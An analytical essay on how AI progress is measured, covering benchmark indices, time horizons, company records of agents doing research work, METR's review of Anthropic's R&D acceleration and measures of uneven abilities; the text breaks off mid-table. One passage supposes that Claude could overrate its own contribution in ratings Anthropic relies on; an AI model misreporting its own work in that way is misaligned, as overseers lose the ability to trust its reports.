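Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, as did the first reasoning models. Most of these benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and multi-step problems. If such tests make up more of the index, its measure of "general capability" becomes closer to a measure of reasoning. Suppose reasoning had always improved by 14 points a year and everything else by 6. An index that gave reasoning a quarter of the weight would rise by 8 points a year. If reasoning had three quarters of the weight, the index would rise by 12 points a year, even though neither ability had improved any faster.

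Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep when he switched off a part of the fitting that shrinks the slopes. He would expect this if the tests had moved towards the new models' strengths. He also offers the more ordinary explanation that most of the models in the data are recent and score near the top of the older benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks' slopes look flatter.

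For time horizons, he points to the shift from METR's single-step tasks (SWAA) to its longer ones (mostly HCAST). A longer task resembles a chain of single steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step chain 36% of the time. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes the chain 67% of the time. Steady improvement in single steps could therefore look like acceleration once the longer tasks start to determine the scores.

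The timing fits this second explanation poorly. GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, well beyond the 30-second limit of the single-step tasks, and Epoch AI dated the acceleration in horizons to October 2024. The WeirdML results fit Lewis's account better, since WeirdML is a single benchmark and showed no acceleration. But Epoch AI has suggested that WeirdML scores didn't accelerate because of a lack of targeted training.

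Meng and colleagues found some direct evidence that harder tests favour newer models. They compared 66 models on 1,055 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard. The models worked without a scaffold, so better scaffolds could not affect the comparison. The researchers estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked its results on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with the 18% predicted by the older pattern.

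That difference multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, or e^0.40. This would equal 5 ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 2 on one with ARC-AGI's. Under the assumption about slopes that Meng and colleagues think fits their data best, the odds are multiplied by about 2.1, or e^0.74, which would equal 9 and 4 points. Between April 2024 and GPT-5's release in August 2025, the record rose about 10 points more than it would have at the earlier pace. If one competitive-programming benchmark is a fair guide to the rest, a shift towards harder tests could therefore explain between a fifth and most of the acceleration. The uncertainty is large, and the effect was not statistically clear when the researchers allowed for differences between model families.

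Epoch AI could test Lewis's explanation by refitting the index, either scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release or choosing benchmarks with similar slopes from the whole period. If the bend disappeared, that would strongly support his explanation, provided enough data remained to detect a bend. If it survived, the case for real acceleration would be stronger but not conclusive. Lewis himself expects the bend to weaken only mildly with older benchmarks.

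A cleaner test would be to give one large set of new tasks to models from before and after the change. Meng and colleagues note that the leading older models can no longer be tested this way because companies have stopped offering access to them. Progress on WeirdML was fast even if it was steady rather than accelerating.

### Time, money and forecasts

One commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. Another thought he had overstated the contrast between the ECI and time horizons, since steady gains on the ECI correspond to exponential gains in time horizons. Epoch AI's description of the ECI supports this, as about 5 points corresponded to each doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Lewis also thinks the two charts show the same trend on different axes, so the disagreement is over whether either axis measures capability.

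The time a task takes a person has a true zero and a real unit. The newsletter Understanding AI compared GPT-2's tasks, which take people two seconds, with GPT-5's, which take about three hours, and called the latter 5,400 times "harder". That figure is correct as a ratio of human working times but has no clear meaning as a ratio of difficulty, since the same gap is just over 12 doublings on a logarithmic scale.

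Longer tasks also tend to be worth more, because employers pay for labour by the hour, so a doubled horizon has some practical meaning even if "doubled capability" has none. But METR has cautioned that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can automate. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take a person longer to fix. Some achievements may not convert into hours at all. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* expresses doubt that one unit of time can measure difficulties as different as persuading a head of state to end a war and discovering the laws of electromagnetism.

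Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Zhu uses capability scores to adjust AI prices for quality. The scores' zero and unit are arbitrary, but neither choice affects the resulting price index.

A trend measured in a real unit can still be unreliable. The reader who said that specialists agreed with Lewis also liked revenue as a measure, but noted that if Anthropic's growth continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

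Many useful statements about capability do not depend on which scale is used. If one model beats another on a fixed test, it still does so after any rescaling that keeps the order. Such a rescaling also doesn't affect a forecast that models will reach a certain level by a certain date. For example, models reach a horizon of 16 hours on the same day that the base-2 logarithm of their horizon in hours reaches 4.

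The choice of scale matters when forecasting with a straight line. If the best horizon goes from two hours to four in six months, a straight line through the hours predicts six hours six months later, and a straight line through the logarithms predicts eight. Later measurements can show which line predicts better. So far the line through the logarithms has done much better for METR's tasks, which is a good reason to use it for forecasting, whether or not capability itself can double.

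### Which doubling claims have a definite meaning

A doubling claim is well defined if it is about a quantity with a true zero and includes a way to measure it. The table shows whether the main forms of the claim meet these conditions.

| Claim | Is it well defined? |
|---|---|
| AI is twice as capable as a year ago | No, because capability has no agreed zero or unit |
| The ECI has doubled | No, because Epoch AI could change the answer by moving the zero |
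| The ECI is rising twice as fast as before | Only if one accepts the assumed curve and the choice of benchmarks |
| The 50% time horizon on a named set of tasks doubles every four months | Yes, for those tasks and that way of timing people |
| The odds of success on a named benchmark double every six months | Yes, for that benchmark |
| The cost of reaching a fixed score halves every four months | Yes, for that score |

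Even well-defined claims about the same models can give very different rates. In the workers' ratings, task length doubled at a very different rate from the one at which failures halved, and neither rate is the true speed of AI progress.

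## What AI companies' records of delegated work show

A doubling time measured on a benchmark applies only to that benchmark's tasks. AI companies can also record what happens when their employees delegate real work to agents. This work wasn't designed to be easy to score, and it produces results that someone needs. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on such work, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

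### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on September 6, reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Coding agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build its infrastructure.

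Median daily spending reached $2,400 in October, about four times the August figure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI noted that a move to more expensive models could explain some of the increase. Spending and running time measure activity rather than success, since an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as many hours to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem.

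Posts in OpenAI's internal help channel, where researchers ask other teams for technical support, declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions after attendance fell. Both are indirect signs that agents were useful. Employees said agents were especially good at fixing problems with the company's own research systems, which no public benchmark covers.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from records of researchers' sessions with agents whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. From January to July, success generally rose across the groups, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours tasks with a clear result, such as repairing a program, over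 tasks such as interpreting an experiment.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on November 18, with an updated method and estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's results, as EconoTimes reported them. The last two come from applying METR's formula to those results.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
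| Unassisted success, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation treats each group as if all its tasks had the length at its geometric middle, 2.83 or 5.66 hours. In October the odds of success were 0.852 in the shorter group and 0.538 in the longer one. Doubling the length therefore divided the odds by 1.58, and METR's slope β is log2(1.58), or 0.66. The 50% horizon follows from

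h = 2.83 × 0.852^(1/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours,

and multiplying by (1/4)^(1/0.66) gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew by only 30%, a doubling time of about 19 months. Success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and widened the gap between the two horizons.

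The 80% horizons are sensitive to small changes in the data because they are far shorter than any task in it. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have risen to 28 minutes, even though performance was worse. If the estimated human times contain errors as large as those in METR's own estimates, the errors would also flatten the curve and make the 80% horizon look too short.

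### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. Success varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

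With differences that large, a change in the mix of tasks could in principle produce the whole rise. If researchers had delegated only the second kind of task in March, and the first kind made up 39% of the total by October, average success would have climbed from 25% to 46% even if the agents had not improved at all. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one would still exaggerate the agents' progress.

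People can also start to delegate harder work. OpenAI's September post reported that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found a similar change among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who had asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. If researchers give agents harder problems as soon as they can handle the old ones, the success rate understates progress. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

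A fixed benchmark avoids the problem by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI could do something similar by keeping a sample of the requests from March, and the code as it was then, and running later agents on them. Comparing the results with the live success rate would show how much of any rise in that rate came from better agents and how much from better choices about what to delegate.

Success rates also leave out much of what researchers think of the work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that interviewees in the November study criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", a term for plentiful, low-quality output. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge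 in ideas.

Errors may also surface only after a task appears finished. On October 6 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematicians can find such an error by reading the proof, but a faulty analysis of a training run may go unnoticed until someone builds on it. A classifier reviewing the session could also count the faulty analysis as a success.

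OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but an answer that high suggests that agents do more than keep researchers busy.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam used these records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compared the companies' internal horizons at 80% success with horizons predicted from benchmark scores. He took Google's data from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model. For the models the companies were using, the predictions were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizon predicted for the frontier on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

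Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that METR's formula gives for the company's October results. Two companies with different models and staff had similar horizons, both far shorter than the benchmarks suggested. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks with clear-cut results, because a program has to score them.

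The predictions start from ECI scores. The usual conversion has the form

horizon = h0 × 2^((E − E0)/s),

where E is the model's ECI score, h0 and E0 are the horizon and score of a reference model, and s is the number of points that go with each doubling. Epoch AI put s at about 5 when it launched the index. GPT-5 scored 150 and had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks. A model at 162.5, the record that Epoch AI reported in September, would then have an 80% horizon of

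25 × 2^(12.5/5) ≈ 141 minutes,

or about 2.4 hours.

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is 11 times the 2.4-hour estimate, which supports one of the objections he lists, that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. The conversion from points to hours is exponential, so a small disagreement about points becomes a large one about hours. Using the 2.4-hour estimate reduces the gap to OpenAI's internal horizon from 133-fold to 12-fold.

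Using METR's direct measurements instead of the ECI conversion still leaves a large gap. In November the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. If their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, as in METR's original data, they were roughly 4.5 to 7 hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, because the frontier prediction draws on the strongest models from any company, and a Claude model held the ECI record. It does not explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps well, because those compare OpenAI and Google with predictions for their own models. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not published records as detailed as OpenAI's.

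His list also includes impossible tasks. Researchers may ask an agent for something nobody could do, for example because the necessary data does not exist, while METR aims to give models only tasks that can be completed. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, success on the rest would be 54% in the shorter group and 41% in the longer one, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 to about 34 minutes. If a fifth or more were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% success, and no 80% horizon would exist. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of the gap at 80%. OpenAI could test this by having people attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed.

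The gap is smaller at 50%, where uncertainty about the slope matters less. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's records. Some difference is unsurprising because people reject much of the AI-written code that passes automated tests.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for the doubling claim than its size, since a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. The March and October figures also suggest slower growth. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow 3.9-fold in seven months, compared with 2.6-fold for OpenAI's implied 50% horizon and 1.3-fold for its 80% horizon. The gap would have widened by half at 50% success and tripled at 80%. The evidence for slower growth in real work therefore comes mostly from the 80% horizon,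 which is the less certain of the two, and a shift towards harder tasks could have held both down. Even so, the implied 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is much faster than doubling every year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has published less about its delegated work. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate weights tasks by the time people would need to do them. It measures how the company divides its work, while OpenAI's measure tracks how often agents succeed. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it would be higher if Claude overrated its contribution.

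METR examined Anthropic using internal information between August 12 and October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR also saw scores for unreleased models, data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

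METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that unreleased models made a difference, since an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7. Outsiders who see only released models cannot detect this part of the acceleration.

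Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The lower figure also fits nostalgebraist's argument that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. A late adopter's progress is measured against a slower baseline, so its acceleration looks larger.

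METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.9 is the increase over the earlier rate). METR had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, so the 80% is a judgment rather than a measured effect.

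METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can examine the AECI calculation, but they have to trust METR's judgment on much of the other evidence for these conclusions.

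### A doubled rate and a doubled capability

AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A doubled pace of development doesn't mean that the models became twice as capable, because that also depends on how capable they already were.

If the points on an index such as the ECI are equal steps, a doubled rate means gaining, say, 28 points a year instead of 14.

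For a quantity that grows exponentially, doubling the rate halves the doubling time and squares the annual factor. If time horizons had been doubling every seven months, they would now double every three and a half, and the annual factor would rise from 3.3 to about 10.8. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate would give annual factors from about 5 to 35.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. She reasoned that capability depends on both better methods and more training computation. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

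Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power).

With computing power fixed, a two- to threefold improvement requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so she put the necessary gain at perhaps tenfold. She considered this estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour. If labour mattered more than computing power, a smaller gain would be enough.

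Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain, surprisingly close to her estimate. But self-reports are a weak check. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions and earlier research in which people struggled to answer similar questions accurately. Lifland and colleagues also warned that such reports may be too optimistic. An employee can see that an agent wrote a program in ten minutes, but can't directly observe how the whole project would have gone without the agent.

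Counts of code are precise and don't rely on people's impressions, but they are only loosely related to research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. The calculation treats new code as no wordier or worse than old code, but complaints about AI slop at OpenAI give some reason to doubt this. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

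### Who decides what to publish

Companies choose which of their records to release, and their incentives conflict. High success rates help them sell agents, but evidence of rapid acceleration can trigger obligations under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's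 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

OpenAI's unflattering disclosures are somewhat more credible than the rest, because a company that only wanted to advertise its agents would have had little reason to report 25% success at writing code for running its models, or its own researchers' complaints. Its activity figures are less informative, since both useful and wasteful agents increase them. Naam called for Anthropic and other companies to disclose as much as OpenAI, which would at least let outsiders compare success on tasks of similar length. They would still need a common way to estimate human time and decide what counts as success, preferably applied by someone outside the companies.

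## How uneven abilities are documented

Documenting jaggedness requires comparing AI systems with people. OpenAI's agents did far better at some kinds of research work than at others, but that gap alone is not evidence of jaggedness, because people might find the same kinds of work harder.

### The consultants' experiment of 2023

The paper that popularised the word "jagged" describes an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, Mollick and their co-authors recruited 758 consultants and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person.

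About half the consultants then did 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas for a neglected market, dividing customers into groups and drafting marketing copy. The researchers expected GPT-4 to handle this work well. Consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those who didn't, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher. Those who had scored below average on the first task gained the most.

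The other half had to advise a clothing company's chief executive on which of its three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. Details in the interviews changed the answer that the spreadsheet alone seemed to give. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. On average, access to AI lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

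Both assignments were ordinary consulting work, and the second was not obviously unsuitable for AI. But the experiment measured people working with GPT-4, so the loss depended on how much they trusted its advice as well as on its mistakes. Consultants who recognised the bad advice would have lost only the time they spent reading it.

The researchers had also designed the brand question so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The result shows that a skilled job can include such tasks, but not how common they are. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, summarise the experiment as finding that what AI can automate does not correlate with what people find difficult. One task outside the frontier is not enough to establish that. In METR's original software tasks, the time people needed for a task predicted models' average success well,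 so human difficulty can be a good guide to AI performance within a field, even if there are striking exceptions.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to put a number on unevenness. They first express a model's score on each task in terms of how much people's scores vary:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores.

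A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average, which is better than about 84% of people if their scores follow a bell curve. Models can be so far above people on some tasks that a single result would swamp all the others, so any z above 3 counts as 3 and any z below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores across N tasks:

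J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z − average z)²].

The index measures only how much a model's standing relative to people varies from task to task. A model that is two standard deviations better than people on every task has an index of zero, as does one that is two standard deviations worse on every task.

The paper's example uses two tests, the AIME mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. People averaged 6.24 out of 15 on the AIME (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% on the puzzles (standard deviation 22.8 points).

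| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| z in mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% | 75% |
| z in visual reasoning | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics result is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the visual result is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With only two tests, the index is half the distance between the results, 3.01 / 2, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but much more on the visual puzzles, so the distance shrank to 1.82 and the index to 0.91.

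Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method and do not endorse the two benchmarks. The fall in the index is weak evidence that Gemini models have become more even, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little left to gain in mathematics. A perfect score corresponds to a z of only 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so any model that was strong in mathematics and weak on puzzles would look smoother as it improved. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47.

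Adding a single task can reverse the trend. If both models also took a third test and scored two standard deviations below people on it, the index would be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, a slight rise instead of a large fall. The index would rise because the newer model's other scores are further above this weakest one.

The choice of human baseline affects the indexes just as much. People who sit the AIME have qualified through an earlier contest, so the example compares the models with talented students on mathematics and with a more ordinary group of adults on the puzzles. If ordinary adults averaged one mark on the AIME, with a standard deviation of one mark, both models would be more than 12 standard deviations above that average. Their indexes would then be 2.01 and 1.26 with clipping, and both would exceed 6 without it.

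Very easy tasks create the opposite problem. If nearly everyone scores between 96% and 100% on a task, with a standard deviation of one point, a model that scores 92% is several standard deviations below average. An occasional slip then counts as an extreme weakness in the index. Many of the best-known examples of jaggedness, such as the advice to walk to the repair shop, involve easy tasks on which people hardly differ.

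An index of zero is also a strange standard, because no individual would meet it. The baseline is an average over many people, each of whom is better at some things than others. If the same group took both tests and their scores had a correlation of 0.3, about one person in eight would have a gap between the two z-scores at least as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about one in 90 would have a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro's profile on these two tests would therefore be unremarkable for an individual. Reporting how the index varies among people would make a model's value much easier to interpret.

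The list of tasks could come from human cognitive abilities, from practical skills, or from what people actually use AI for. Lists of cognitive abilities are short, with about ten to twenty main headings, but knowing that a model has weak working memory does little to predict whether it can do someone's accounts. Lists of practical skills are easier to apply but can be long, and one European classification has about 14,000 entries. Records of AI use show which abilities matter in practice, though they change as the models and the economy change. Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing the measured profile with the unevenness that users notice. The two may differ because people vary in how well they write prompts.

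### Cognitive profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores two models on ten cognitive abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests, and each contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100.

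| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total slightly more than doubled in the 29 months between the two models. It cannot double again, since 57 is more than half the maximum. Progress was very uneven. Mathematics rose by six points and reasoning by seven, while three abilities did not change.

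Whether the profile became more or less even depends on the measure. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose slightly in absolute terms, from 2.7 to 3.1 points, but fell by almost half as a share of the average score. Neither calculation reflects superhuman abilities, because a model that is far better than an educated adult at mathematics still gets 10 points. The jaggedness index would record such an advantage, up to three standard deviations.

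The equal weights are open to dispute because a system with no long-term memory storage loses only 10 points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Companies partly work around this weakness by letting models read very long inputs or search stored notes, which Reynolds regards as imitations of lasting memory.

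*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes counting severe weaknesses more heavily, on the grounds that an extreme deficiency in one area usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. It combines the scores using different values of an exponent p. The standard formula for such an average is

total = [(1/10) × Σ(scoreᵖ)]^(1/p),

with each score expressed as a percentage. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. When p is 0.5, low scores count for more, and the results are 15% and 49%. As p approaches zero, both totals fall to zero, because a single score of zero is enough to cancel everything else. The same two profiles therefore show a doubling, a threefold gain or no progress, depending on how much a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

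*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a newer framework that keeps the abilities separate. It would test AI systems and a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties and report where each system ranks among the people on each faculty. A system might rank above the median person on every faculty, for example, or in the top 1% on some and below the median on others. The published profiles are hypothetical examples of how results would be presented, so they don't show how uneven any existing system is.

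### Work that people have to judge

Cognitive profiles divide abilities by subject, but a task can also be hard for AI because nobody can quickly check the result. In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but the results were very different on METR's two more open-ended tests.

In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful. However, Newsroom America reported that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Both judgments can be right if a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful.

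An important limitation of this test as evidence of jaggedness is that it does not show how often another researcher, given the same brief and time, would produce a design useful enough to meet the standard set by experienced staff. Few first drafts of an evaluation may be good enough, whoever writes them. A result of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If a model produced ten designs and none was useful, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

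In the other test, held in November, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had given Opus 5.5 a similar task in September, before the model's release, using the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA). The November test probably used LMCA too. The dataset, from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper and colleagues, 2026), contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater gave each critique seven marks between 0 and 1 for qualities such as strength, clarity and whether it addresses something central to the position.

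*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which also uses the dataset, explains how a model's marks are compared with the human rater's. For a critique that the rater found reasonably clear, the error is

0.5 × |overall| + 0.2 × |centrality × strength| + 0.1 × |clarity| + 0.1 × |correctness| + 0.05 × |dead weight| + 0.05 × |single issue|,

where each pair of vertical bars stands for the size of the difference between the model's mark and the rater's. For an unclear critique, only the overall mark and clarity count, with equal weight. Suppose the two agree on everything except the overall mark, where the model gives 0.6 and the rater 0.8. The error is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1.

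On a test scored this way, a model does worse than people if it disagrees with the rater more than other people do. The disagreement may reflect poor judgment, but a model would also lose marks for noticing a flaw the rater had missed. Mathematics avoids this problem because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether the examiner expected it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) applied the same idea to research proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

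Guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error on Fable 5's result is about 10 points, so the model may have done no better than chance. The gap between the model and people is clearer, but the selection of pairs probably widened it. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments they were strongly confident in and looked for cases where people agree. This makes the test's answers reliable, but it also removes the comparisons that people find hardest.

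### Research judgment when results can be scored

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark with a similar name, produced the opposite result. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tested the last two on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or protecting a model against hostile prompts.

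The researchers separated judgment from programming skill. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports back. The model then chooses the next experiment. The model has 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and up to 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts with relevant research experience, at least two for each problem, worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. They were paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

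The main result is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach a score / model's chip hours to reach the same score.

The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and the model passes it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes lower and the expert had passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each problem and combined the multipliers with a geometric mean.

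Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This result is more impressive because the model's average over all its runs was compared with the best human attempt on each problem, out of about three on average. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did. But the interval accounts only for variation between problems and between the model's runs, not for which experts happened to take part. A stronger person on two or three of the problems could have lowered the multiplier considerably. Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven problems it did not refuse, with an interval that extends below 1, so it may not have been better than the experts.

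TasteVal also gives two very different growth rates for the same models:

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
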